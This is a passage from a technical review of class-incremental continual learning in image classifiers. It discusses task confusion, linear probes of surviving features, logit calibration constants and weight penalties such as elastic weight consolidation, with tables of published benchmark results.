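The product rule given at the beginning offers a different way to divide the problem. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, built a theory on it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for an image $x$ of class $c$ in task $t$,

$$-\log p(c \mid x) = -\log p(t \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, t).$$

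The class-incremental loss is the loss for identifying the task plus the loss for identifying the class within that task. Neither term can be negative, so the total is small exactly when both terms are small.

Kim and colleagues connect the task term to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a model knows. They consider a detector for each task that estimates the probability that an image belongs to it, and prove that good detectors yield good task identification and vice versa. But the detectors' errors add up. Suppose there are ten tasks, the right detector gives an image 0.95, and each of the nine others gives it 0.05. Dividing by the sum leaves the right task with a probability of only $0.95/1.40$, or 68%.

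The theory applies to a finished network, however it was trained, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no method for obtaining a good one. Their experiments are more informative about forgetting, and used two methods that nearly eliminate it without storing any images. HAT blocks changes to the units that earlier tasks rely on, and SupSup finds a separate subnetwork for each task. At test time, every task's part of the network scores the image, and the highest score determines the prediction. Kim and colleagues also combined both methods with CSI, a technique for detecting unfamiliar inputs that uses rotated copies of images as training examples of them.

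| Method | MNIST, task given | MNIST, task not given | CIFAR-100, task given | CIFAR-100, task not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 99.9% | 81.9% | 84.0% | 41.1% |
| SupSup | 99.6% | 70.1% | 87.9% | 44.6% |
| HAT with CSI | 99.9% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| SupSup with CSI | 99.0% | 80.7% | 93.0% | 65.1% |

HAT loses half its accuracy on CIFAR-100 when it has to identify the task, although it has forgotten almost nothing. No account based on forgetting alone predicts this drop, so it may be the best evidence for the third view.

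The same figures also show the limits of that view. HAT never trains on classes from different tasks together, yet it reaches 82% on MNIST and 41% on ten tasks of CIFAR-100, where sequential fine-tuning typically scores 20% and 8%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ between studies, but the lack of joint training across tasks evidently does not cause the collapse by itself, so something else must also drive the old classes' accuracy to zero.

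CSI raised HAT's score on CIFAR-100 by 22 points. Part of the gain came from better classification within tasks, where accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. But if HAT had kept the same proportion of that accuracy without the task label as before, its score would have risen only to about 45%. Most of the gain must therefore have come from identifying the task more accurately.

A network can also be strongly biased towards recent tasks even when its detection is good. Kim and colleagues measured how well each task's scores rank its own images above all others, with 100 as a perfect result. Adding a constant to all of a task's scores does not change this ranking. Learning without Forgetting, which they group with the replay methods, scored 88.3 on this measure and had an accuracy of 45.3%, while BiC, the bias-correction method, scored 87.9 and had an accuracy of 52.9%. Kim and colleagues attribute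 Learning without Forgetting's lower accuracy to its strong bias towards later tasks. Rescaling its scores within each task raised its accuracy to 51.8%, although the ranking became slightly worse.

Later work still divides the problem this way. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) extends the theory to inputs that belong to no task learned so far. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that an ordinary detector doesn't use the replayed examples and knowledge of other tasks that are available to a class-incremental learner.

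### How much the missing features cost

Task confusion could arise because the features do not separate old classes from new ones, or because the output layer does not use features that do. To test the features, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained two versions of a network on CIFAR-100 with stored examples. In one version, the loss compared each image's class with all classes so far. In the other, the loss compared it only with classes from the same task, and so did not directly train the feature extractor to separate the tasks.

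After each task, they froze the features of both versions and retrained each output layer on an equal number of stored images from every class. Both output layers were therefore trained on all classes together, and only the features differed.

| Stored images per class | 10 tasks, all classes compared | 10 tasks, within tasks only | 20 tasks, all classes compared | 20 tasks, within tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
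| 5 | 19.1% | 20.1% | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| 20 | 40.6% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 26.8% |
| All | 66.8% | 56.6% | 67.0% | 51.8% |

When the networks kept all earlier data, leaving out the comparisons between tasks lowered accuracy by 10 points with ten tasks and 15 with twenty. The larger loss with twenty tasks makes sense, because smaller tasks contain fewer comparisons. But features trained only within tasks were still good enough for 57% accuracy over 100 classes. Learning to separate ten classes from one another apparently produces features that also separate many of them from the other ninety.

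With 20 images per class, the better version scored 26 points lower than it did with all the data. The within-task version gained 22 points from the extra data, even though its feature extractor made no comparisons between tasks. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that better features for the individual tasks matter more than features for telling tasks apart, and suggest that tasks trained together improve one another's features. Some of the 22 points may simply come from the output layer, which also had far more images to train on.

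They also conclude, less securely, that forgetting is not the main cause of the low accuracy. They base this on a measure they call cumulative forgetting. After task $k$, they test the network on all classes learned so far, and later they repeat the test with answers restricted to those same classes, so that the growing number of possible wrong answers has no effect. With 20 stored images per class and ten tasks, ordinary forgetting was 28.8 points and cumulative forgetting was only 0.4.

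The cumulative forgetting measure starts from the accuracy at the end of task $k$. By then, training on that task has already damaged what the network learned on earlier tasks, and this damage lowers the starting accuracy instead of counting as forgetting. With five stored images per class, cumulative forgetting was only 1.6 points, even though the network ended at 19.1% accuracy. All the networks also used replay, which protects old knowledge, so the experiment does not show that forgetting is minor in sequential fine-tuning, which has no replay.

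### The disputed 100/T bound

Khademi Nori and Kim use their framework to predict the bound of $100/T$ per cent mentioned earlier, for methods that protect old knowledge but never train across tasks. They offer it as a hypothesis, and their results agree with it. On ten tasks of CIFAR-100, no weight penalty or distillation method they tested exceeded the predicted 10%.

Van de Ven and colleagues had found a similar failure of weight penalties in their 2022 comparison. Elastic weight consolidation scored 76.3% on CIFAR-100 when each image's task was given, nearly as much as joint training, but only 8.2% when it wasn't. They suggest that such methods fail because they provide no way to compare classes that never appear together. In their view, a network must compare them either during training, through replay, or at test time, by checking an image against a separate template for each class.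 But as in other comparisons between the two settings, part of the drop comes from training on new classes, which pushes down the outputs for old ones.

Other results break the bound. The table shows final accuracy on ten tasks of CIFAR-100, where the limit would be 10%.

| Study | Elastic weight consolidation | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Khademi Nori and Kim | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| van de Ven and colleagues (2022) | 8.2% | 25.6% |
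| Masana and colleagues | 13.1% | 30.2% |

The studies did not all use the same distillation method; the other two used Learning without Forgetting. Masana and colleagues also tested three more weight penalties, which scored between 13.6% and 14.0%. Their versions left the old classes' output weights unchanged, and with that change even unprotected fine-tuning reached 10.1%, so the penalties added only a few points. The Learning without Forgetting result is much harder to dismiss because it is three times the supposed limit.

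Khademi Nori and Kim acknowledge exceptions in the results of Masana and colleagues. They call these exceptions a slight discrepancy and leave the explanation to future work.

Kim and colleagues had already published a more extreme case in 2022. OWM, a method that restricts each update to directions that earlier inputs do not use, scored 95.8% on five tasks of MNIST without replay, where the limit would be 20%. This is possibly because its updates hardly change any output on old images, including the outputs for classes still to come. If those outputs start low on images of zeros and stay low, the network can tell zeros from later digits without any old data. The effect is weaker on photographs. OWM scored 28.9% on ten tasks of CIFAR-100 and 8.6% on ten tasks of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

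The bound fails because it assumes that a network has no way to tell which task an input belongs to. A network that is perfect within every task would score $100/T$ if it picked the task at random or assigned everything to the last task, but a better network may be possible. Even a network that has never compared cats with rabbits may have features that differ between them, and its scores may then identify the task better than chance, as they clearly do in HAT.

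### Generative classifiers

If the missing comparison is the problem, a classifier that doesn't need it should escape the collapse. Ordinary networks are discriminative. They learn $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the image. A generative classifier instead learns $p(x \mid y)$, how probable an image is for each class, and applies Bayes' rule at test time:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

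Van de Ven and colleagues, who proposed this approach for class-incremental learning in 2021, pointed out that new data bias the two quantities differently. While the network trains on rabbits and ducks, no recent image is a cat, so the best estimate of $p(\text{cat} \mid x)$ from recent data is zero for every image. But the rabbit images contain no misleading information about what cats look like, $p(x \mid \text{cat})$. The class frequencies $p(y)$ do change, but a simple count of the labels can track them.

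They trained one variational autoencoder per class, using only that class's images. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, and it can also estimate how probable an image is. In the matrix of Khademi Nori and Kim, a generative classifier has entries only on the diagonal, one for each class and none for pairs of classes. Their feasibility theorem, that the whole classifier is optimal if every class's model is optimal, follows directly.

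Khademi Nori and Kim tested this method alongside SLDA, which fits a linear classifier to fixed features and likewise summarises the data class by class.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 19.9% | 18.7% | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| SLDA | 87.3% | 38.3% | 44.5% | 70.8% |
| One autoencoder per class | 93.8% | 56.0% | 49.5% | 70.8% |
| Joint training | 98.2% | 82.1% | 54.1% | 71.9% |

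The autoencoders close at least 90% of the gap to joint training on three benchmarks, but only 59% on CIFAR-10, where they had to model the photographs from scratch. On CIFAR-100 and CORe50, all the autoencoders work on features from the same pretrained layers. SLDA does nearly as well on those two benchmarks without learning any features of its own, so much of the autoencoders' success there depends on pretraining. The method is also slow. Van de Ven and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each probability estimate, so classifying one image among 100 classes takes a million.

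These results do not isolate task confusion as the cause of the collapse. Because every class has its own autoencoder, training on rabbits cannot overwrite the cat model's weights or push down its output. The design removes all three suspected causes at once. Khademi Nori and Kim credit the separate parts, rather than generative modelling, with preventing forgetting. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) has the same limitation. It compares newer image generators with discriminative networks trained on two groups of five ImageNet classes, one after the other, but it trains a separate generator for each group.

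Khademi Nori and Kim nevertheless conclude that generative modelling, either for replay or for the classification itself, is essential to optimal class-incremental learning. HAT with CSI is evidence against this. It also gives each task protected parts of the network, but it is discriminative and replays nothing, and it scored 94.4% on MNIST and 87.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 score is above the 82.1% that joint training reached in the table because the network and training were much stronger, so it is little evidence of which approach is better. But the result suggests that a classifier does not need to model the images themselves to separate classes it has never seen together, provided that each task's part can recognise inputs that do not belong to it.

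## How much old knowledge survives in the network

A network that misclassifies every old image may still contain much of what it learned about the old classes. How much survives, and in what form, depends on which of the three explanations is right. If training mainly pushes the old classes' outputs down, old images should still produce good features, and only the final scores should be unusable. If training overwrites shared weights, the features should be damaged too. If the network never compared classes from different tasks, it should still distinguish classes from the same task, such as 2 and 3, and fail only on pairs from different tasks, such as 1 and 2.

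Researchers have three main ways to measure how much old knowledge survives. The simplest is task-known accuracy, which is how often the network scores the correct class highest when its answers are restricted to the old task's classes. This requires no further training and removes competition from newer classes, but a low figure doesn't show whether the problem lies in the features or in the old classes' weight vectors.

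A linear probe can show whether a network has lost information about the old classes or its output layer can no longer use that information. The experimenter freezes the feature extractor, discards the output layer and trains a new one on labelled images of the old classes. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network whose features merely change places during new training. Each old weight would then multiply the wrong feature and accuracy would collapse, but a probe would score as well as before because the network would have lost no information. A probe can cover one old task or all classes at once, but only a probe that covers all classes can show whether the features separate one task's classes from another's.

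The experimenter can also correct the logits after training by adding one constant to the logits of all the old classes. Like the offset of Deng and colleagues, this leaves the order among the old classes unchanged, so accuracy on old images cannot exceed task-known accuracy. A large enough constant always achieves that maximum, but it also makes the network label new images as old classes, so the evaluation must also include accuracy on the new classes.

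| Main cause of the collapse | Answer restricted to the old task | Linear probe | Adding a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old outputs pushed down | High accuracy | High accuracy | Restores most of the loss |
| Shared weights overwritten | Low accuracy | Low accuracy | Restores little |
| Classes never compared across tasks | High accuracy | High within a task, lower over all classes | Restores part of the loss |

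### What remains when the answer is restricted

Hidekel and Raviv measured task-known accuracy in the experiment described earlier, in which a network with one shared output layer learns the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. They compared sequential fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation and with their own method, which penalizes changes in the old outputs. The figures are averages over three runs and cover only held-out images of the old digits.

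| Training on the new digits | Old images labelled as new digits | Accuracy on old images | Task-known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 100% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.7% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Penalty on changes in old outputs | 0.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

With the new digits excluded, the fine-tuned network classified only 29.8% of the old digits correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among five. Adding the same constant to all the old digits' scores could not have raised its accuracy on them any further. This rules out the simplest version of the pushed-down view, in which the old scores all fall together and keep their order.

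Confusion among the old digits does not prove that the features were damaged, because training on a new class lowers each old class's score by an amount that depends on the probability the network gives that class. Suppose the network trains on a 9 and gives the similar-looking 4 a probability of 0.4 but 0 a probability of only 0.1. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the dot product between this image's features and those of an old 4 is 0.6, the old image's score for 4 falls by 0.024 and its score for 0 by only 0.006. Enough such steps could give a wrong old digit the highest score without any change in the features. Squared-error loss, which Hidekel and Raviv's theory assumes, could do more harm, since it trains every old output towards zero on new images. Only a probe could have settled whether the features survived, and this experiment did not include one.

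Under elastic weight consolidation, the network kept most of its ability to tell the old digits apart, but its ordinary accuracy on them was almost as low as without protection. A network with near-zero accuracy on old classes can therefore retain much or little of what it learned about them.

When the network labels old images as new digits, Hidekel and Raviv call it inter-task confusion. But recency bias would produce the same errors, and adding a constant to the scores for old digits would have helped to distinguish the two. Their penalty removed all of these errors, but the test included no images of new digits, so it cannot show how many of those the protected network would have labelled as old.

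### Why separate outputs give a different answer

Task-incremental results suggest that far more old knowledge survives. When Hidekel and Raviv gave each pair of digits its own output layer, sequential fine-tuning ended at 92.2% accuracy on Split MNIST. Forgetting was 9.4 points, which implies an average of about 90% on the four older pairs.

The gap between 90% and 29.8% is partly due to the easier question, since guessing gives 50% with two digits and 20% with five. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy, 90% on two digits is about 80 and 29.8% on five digits is about 12. The large remaining difference probably comes more from how the networks were trained, although the tasks also differed in number and size.

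With separate outputs, the loss for the new task doesn't include the old weight vectors, so they stay exactly as they were and the gradient doesn't push the features away from them. New training can disturb the old task only by changing the shared hidden layers.

Restricting a shared output layer to the old classes at test time gives no such protection. By then, every training step has lowered the old classes' scores by uneven amounts and changed the features accordingly. Deleting the new classes' scores stops them from competing with the old ones but does not undo those changes. The 92.2% therefore cannot be used to estimate how much old knowledge a collapsed class-incremental network retains.

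The two procedures are the same if the loss covers only the current task's classes, as in the labels trick, because separate output layers are then equivalent to a single layer. This makes the CIFAR-100 results of Masana and colleagues easier to interpret. The fine-tuned network in the table appears to be their variant that leaves old output weights unchanged, because its score of 10.1% matches that variant's. The other two methods protect old knowledge without stored images.

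| Method | Task known | Task not known |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, old output weights untouched | 38.3% | 10.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 56.7% | 13.1% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 76.6% | 30.2% |
| Blind guessing | 10% | 1% |

If every task started near 80% accuracy, the nine older tasks ended at roughly 34% when the task was known, losing about two-thirds of their accuracy above guessing. The old weight vectors had not moved, so the loss must come from changes in the features.

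Learning without Forgetting is near the opposite extreme. Its task-known accuracy is close to the 80.7% that the networks reached on their first task, so knowledge within tasks is nearly intact. But without the task label, its accuracy is 36 points below the 66.3% reached by joint training. Overwriting explains very little of that gap. Most of it must come from either biased scores or missing comparisons between tasks, and task-known accuracy is not enough to tell which.

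### What linear probes find in the features

Features can change a great deal without becoming less useful. Davari and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks with separate outputs for each. They trained three networks with ordinary cross-entropy and no protection against forgetting. After the tenth task, they fitted a probe to the first task's training images.

| Network | First task, just learned | First task after ten tasks, own outputs | First task after ten tasks, probe |
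|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-18, four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-101, much deeper | 82.9% | 19.8% | 67.9% |

The smallest network lost 61 points when measured with its own output layer, and a new output layer recovered 44 of them. More than two-thirds of the apparent forgetting was a mismatch between old weight vectors and changed features. Researchers call this change in the features representation drift. The result is consistent with a weaker form of the overwriting view, in which new training moves the old features much more than it destroys them.

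Replay's lead over fine-tuning was much smaller when measured with the probe. Replay with 20 stored images per class scored 61.3% on the first task using its own outputs, about 40 points more than fine-tuning. The probe reduced that lead to 11 points.

The two measures also give different results for width. Ramasesh and colleagues had found that wider networks lost about the same share of their accuracy as narrower ones, and the middle column of the table shows the same pattern. But the probe scored almost six points higher on the wider network, so the extra width protected the features, even though the old output weights could not use them.

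Davari and colleagues also repeated the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment in which Ramasesh and colleagues had located the damage near the output. The similarity between the old and new features of a ResNet's last block had fallen to 0.22, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a probe on that block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. The accuracy of probes on earlier blocks changed by little more than a point. The damage was again near the output, but it was much milder than expected from the similarity score.

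All of these networks had separate outputs, and Davari and colleagues left class-incremental learning to future work. A shared output layer might damage the features more, for the reasons given above.

Two studies probed class-incremental networks. Both stored some old images for replay, so neither tested plain sequential fine-tuning. *Towards More Objective Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning* (Cha, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) used ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning* (Kim and Han, 2023) used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and stored 20 images of each old class. Both studies trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary cross-entropy on the new and stored images, froze its features at the end, and fitted a new output layer to the full training data of every class.

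| Benchmark and order of classes | Own outputs | Probe | Probe after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ten tasks of 10 classes | 37.2% | 56.1% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet-100, 50 classes, then ten tasks of 5 | 37.0% | 56.1% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet, 500 classes, then five tasks of 100 | 31.5% | 52.2% | 70.8% |

In each row, the new output layer closes slightly more than half of the gap between the network's own outputs and the joint features. The remaining 18 or 19 points come from deficiencies in the features that no linear output layer could make up for.

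Kim and Han's measurements show where that shortage comes from. After the network had learned the first 500 classes, a probe over all 1,000 scored 60.4%. Joint training on the other 500 raised this to 70.8%, whereas sequential training lowered it to 52.2%. Sequential training therefore lost 8.2 points of existing accuracy and missed a possible gain of 10.4 points. Only the 8.2-point loss is forgetting in the ordinary sense. This division is approximate because the average combines gains and losses. Probe accuracy on each new group of classes peaked just after the network learned it and then fell.

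Cha and colleagues found that with ten equal tasks, probe accuracy over all 100 classes rose from 33.1% after the first task to 56.1% after the last. A first task of only ten classes leaves a lot to learn, and the network evidently learned more from later tasks than it lost. When the first task had 50 classes, probe accuracy fell from 61.2% to 56.1%. Whether sequential training appears to damage or improve the features therefore depends heavily on how good they were after the first task.

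The study by Cha and colleagues compared fine-tuning that replays stored images with AFC, a method that restricts changes to the features that matter most to old classes. On ten equal tasks, AFC scored 54.9% by its own outputs, almost 18 points more than fine-tuning. Yet its probe accuracy was 55.7%, practically the same as fine-tuning's 56.1%. AFC's whole advantage came from how well its output layer used the features, as one would expect if the old classes' scores were the main problem. But replay also protects features, and without it the fine-tuned network's probe accuracy would probably have been lower.

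### Restoring absent classes with one constant

The strongest evidence that old knowledge can survive almost intact comes from a slightly different problem, in which the classifier already knows all the classes before fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned such classifiers on about half of their classes in a new style of image. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs, using either paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 100 classes or sketches of 500. They then tested it in the new style on all the classes, including those absent from fine-tuning. The table shows averages over the two sets of images.

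| Classifier | Fine-tuned classes | Absent classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3% | 3.5% | 43.3% |
| With a constant estimated from the logits | 80.3% | 30.5% | 55.9% |
| With a constant from held-out classes | 60.1% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| With the best constant, chosen on test data | 73.6% | 47.6% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4% | 69.8% | 71.1% |

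After fine-tuning, the network almost never predicted the classes absent from the fine-tuning data. Adding the same constant to all their logits then raised accuracy on these classes to twice what it had been before fine-tuning. The network had kept its knowledge of them and had also learned something about paintings and sketches from the other half of the classes, which helped it recognize classes it had never seen in those styles.

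Mai and colleagues chose the best constant on the test images, so it partly reflects hindsight. They also estimated the constant in two practical ways that used no images of absent classes. One measures how far the absent classes' logits lie below those of the wrong fine-tuned classes on the training images. The other treats some of the fine-tuned classes as absent and picks the constant that balances accuracy between the two groups. Both estimates raised overall accuracy by at least 12 points here, but they divided the gain very differently between fine-tuned and absent classes.

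To find out why this works, Mai and colleagues applied the product rule from the first section, treating the absent classes as one task. Fine-tuning ruined only the first factor, the probability that the image belongs to one of the absent classes. When they allowed only absent classes as answers, accuracy rose during the first few passes and then stayed level.

The order among absent classes survived because their weight vectors all moved in nearly the same direction. No image of an absent class appeared in training, so no update pulled one of these vectors up while pushing another down. On a test image from an absent class, the correct score and the highest wrong score among the absent classes fell by nearly the same amount. The digits experiment evidently lacked this uniform shift.

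Mai and colleagues also tested the features separately from the output layer. They assigned each image to the class with the most similar average features, computing the averages from held-out images. With all classes as possible answers, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the absent classes from 32.5% to 50.5% on the two ImageNet variants. Freezing the output layer during fine-tuning, a common way to protect absent classes, reduced this gain to about four points. Mai and colleagues suggest that the loss can lower the absent classes' scores only by changing the output weights or the features, so when the output weights are frozen, all of the reduction has to come from changing the features. The same effect may limit how much protecting old output weights can help a class-incremental network.

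The result held across a wide range of settings with plain gradient descent, but less reliably with Adam and similar optimisers, which needed small learning rates. The benefit was also smaller when the fine-tuned classes had little in common with the absent ones, such as when the network trained only on sketches of dogs.

A long class-incremental sequence differs from this setup in ways that bear on all three explanations. The pretrained classifier had learned every class together, so it already had features that separate fine-tuned classes from absent ones, and the constant did not have to make up for comparisons missing from training. Its features came from a thousand classes rather than two or ten, so there was less need to rebuild them. It then went through one round of fine-tuning instead of four or nine, and needed only one constant, whereas a sequence would need one for each task.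 Mai and colleagues distinguish their problem from class-incremental learning, which adds new classes to what a model can recognise.

Their experiment therefore isolates the effect of the downward push when the other two causes are weak. The push alone can then lower a class's accuracy from 24% to under 4%, and a single constant can largely undo the drop. With the best constant, accuracy on the absent classes was still 22 points below that of a network fine-tuned on all of them.

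### Surviving knowledge or easy relearning?

A probe learns from old data, which a sequentially trained network does not have. The probe's score could therefore measure how easily the network could relearn the old classes, rather than how much knowledge of them it has retained.

Two results support this objection. Kim and Han's probe reached 60.4% accuracy over 1,000 classes using features learned from only 500 of them, so a network can have good features for a class it never trained on. Davari and colleagues ran a version of the CIFAR-100 experiment with a single pass through the data. Their ResNet-18 had 18.6% accuracy on its first task immediately after learning it, but a probe scored 39.8% on the same task nine tasks later. The network cannot have retained more than it had learned, so the difference must come from features it learned later or from the extra training of the probe itself.

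Both ImageNet studies compared probes before and after new training, which controls for the benefit of the probe's own training. But new tasks can destroy one useful feature and supply another, in which case the probe would show no loss even though the original knowledge was gone.

Probes are still useful despite this objection, because a linear layer can only use distinctions that the features already contain. The objection is also weaker when a small amount of old data is enough. Davari and colleagues trained a network on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes others apart. They then classified images by their distance from class averages, each computed from five random examples. Accuracy on the first task was 48.0%, compared with 20.8% for ordinary fine-tuning using the network's own outputs. The change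 of loss accounts for some of the improvement, but five images per class would hardly be enough to reach this accuracy unless the features were already good.

Masip and colleagues came closer to testing how much of the original knowledge remained. They rebuilt a transformer's old output weights from its original patterns, but this helped little beyond the first task. Their result is compatible with high probe scores because a probe can use any helpful pattern, including new ones. It suggests that some of the information a probe finds has replaced what the network lost.

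Task-known accuracy and constants are less open to the objection, because neither trains new weights on old classes. Both still rely on outside help, since task-known accuracy uses the correct task for every test image and a constant is one well-chosen number. A high score on either is good evidence that the original output weights still work, but a low score is weaker evidence of loss because a probe may still find the information.

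### An experiment that would separate the views

None of these studies applied all three tests to the same collapsed network. A decisive experiment would train a network from scratch on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with a shared output layer, a loss over all classes seen so far, and no stored examples. After the last task, the experimenter would measure task-known accuracy, fit one constant per task on held-out images, and train probes both within each old task and over all 100 classes.

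The probes would need a comparison network trained the same way but without one of the tasks. If a probe for that task scored as well on this network as on the ordinary one, the score would reflect general features rather than surviving knowledge. A network trained on all the tasks jointly would provide the upper reference for the probe over all classes.

If the constants alone brought accuracy close to joint training, the main cause would be the push on old outputs. If the within-task probes fell to the accuracy of probes on the network that had skipped the task, the main cause would be overwriting. If the within-task probes stayed near their original accuracy while the probe over all classes remained far below joint training, that would point to missing comparisons.

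Some of the damage to the features may result from the push on old outputs, so the explanations may overlap. A second run with the loss restricted to the current task's classes would test how much they do. If the within-task probes scored much higher in that run, it would suggest that the push caused that damage, rather than the sharing of weights as such.

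## Whether a balance between stability and plasticity can prevent the collapse

Nothing in the loss of sequential fine-tuning protects old knowledge, so the collapse could simply be the price of too much plasticity. If so, a network that changes less should keep its old classes and still learn new ones. Weight penalties test this idea by minimising

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

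The first term is the loss on the new task. The second is the weight penalty from the first section, with a strength $\lambda$ that the experimenter chooses. Sequential fine-tuning is the case $\lambda = 0$. As $\lambda$ grows, every weight with a nonzero importance $\Omega_i$ stays closer to its old value, and in the limit those weights cannot move. If a poor balance between stability and plasticity is the only cause of the collapse, some value of $\lambda$ should bring accuracy close to that of joint training.

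### One weight and two tasks

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$. Its loss on the old task is $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and its loss on the new task is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Both curves have a curvature of 1. After the old task the weight is 0, so with an importance of 1 the penalised loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\theta^2.$$

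Its slope is $(\theta - 1) + \lambda\theta$, which is zero at $\theta = 1/(1+\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Final weight | Loss on the old task | Loss on the new task | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.41 |

The sum is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where the penalty is identical to the old loss, so the result matches joint training. This is the rationale for weight penalties. The old loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so a quadratic penalty can replace old data that are no longer available.

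A single weight cannot be both 0 and 1, but a network with more weights may not have to compromise. In the two-weight linear model used earlier, the old input $(1, 0)$ should give 1 and the new input $(0.6, 0.8)$ should give 0. If the penalty treats both weights as equally important and $\lambda = 1$, the old input gives 0.82 after training and the new one gives 0.30. But the old output depends only on the first weight. If the penalty applies only to that weight, the second is free to change, and training reaches the weights $(1, -0.75)$, which give the correct output for both inputs for any positive $\lambda$. It can therefore matter more which changes the penalty discourages than how strongly it discourages them.

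### The comparison missing from both terms

We can extend the one-weight model with a second weight $u$ that matters only for telling old classes from new ones. The loss on that comparison is $\frac{1}{2}(u-1)^2$, and $u$ is 0 after the old task. The new-task loss does not depend on $u$, and the penalty is lowest at $u = 0$, so training leaves $u$ at 0 and the comparison loss stays at 0.5 for every value of $\lambda$ in the table.

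In a real network, the comparison between old and new classes (the "across" blocks in the pairwise loss matrix described earlier) depends on many of the same weights as the tasks themselves. Its loss therefore changes with $\lambda$, but only as a side effect. If the softmax covers all classes so far, the new-task loss includes half of this comparison, but as shown earlier, the network can reduce the loss on that half by raising the new classes' scores on every image.

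The missing half concerns old images. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, write it as a condition on every old image $x$ of class $i$ and every new class $j$:

$$w_i^{\top} f(x) > w_j^{\top} f(x).$$

Because $x$ is no longer available when $w_j$ is added for the new task, training never evaluates $w_j$ on $x$, however well the penalty protects the old weights.

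Lesort and colleagues illustrate this with four inputs in a plane. The old task gives weight vectors $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ for classes 0 and 1, which then stay fixed. The new task adds $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 3)$ for classes 2 and 3. The table shows each input's score for each class.

| Input | Correct class | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
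| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

Every input scores highest for the correct class within its own task, but when all four classes are possible answers, every input is assigned to a class from the wrong task. The two new inputs are misclassified because the example trains classes 2 and 3 only against each other. Training with a softmax over all four classes would correct those errors, but no training signal addresses the errors on the old inputs.

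In the example given by Lesort and colleagues, the vectors $(0, -5)$ for class 2 and $(-2, -4)$ for class 3 would classify all four inputs correctly without any change to the old vectors. Good solutions can therefore exist, but the within-task losses and the penalty do not favour them over bad ones. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that a model trained with a weight penalty cannot learn to distinguish classes from different tasks.

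### Freezing the network

At the stable end of the trade-off, the old weights are frozen and only the new classes' output weights train. Masana and colleagues found that such a network ended ten tasks of CIFAR-100 at 14.4% accuracy. A network that stopped training after its first ten classes would score about 8%, so the frozen one learned something about the later classes. When the old classes' output weights were also allowed to train, the network ended at 5.3%, below even sequential fine-tuning. Leaving those few weights unprotected was enough to produce the collapse, even though nearly all of the network's weights were frozen.

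The main drawback of freezing is that features learned from ten classes have to serve for all hundred. The network also misses any improvement that later classes would bring, which was about 10 points of probe accuracy under joint training in Kim and Han's ImageNet experiment. For the same reason, freezing works better after a larger first task. When the first task is small, similarity between tasks does not always make up for it. Masana and colleagues tested frozen features on photographs of 1,000 people's faces, which arrived in 25 tasks of 40 people. Features from the first 40 people did not distinguish the others well enough, although the researchers had expected freezing to work well because the images were so alike.

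### Between the two extremes

Elastic weight consolidation sets each weight's importance from the old data. It uses the average squared slope of the log-probability,

$$\Omega_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right],$$

so a weight is important if a small change in it would alter the old predictions a great deal. The L2 penalty is the simpler version in which every $\Omega_i$ is 1.

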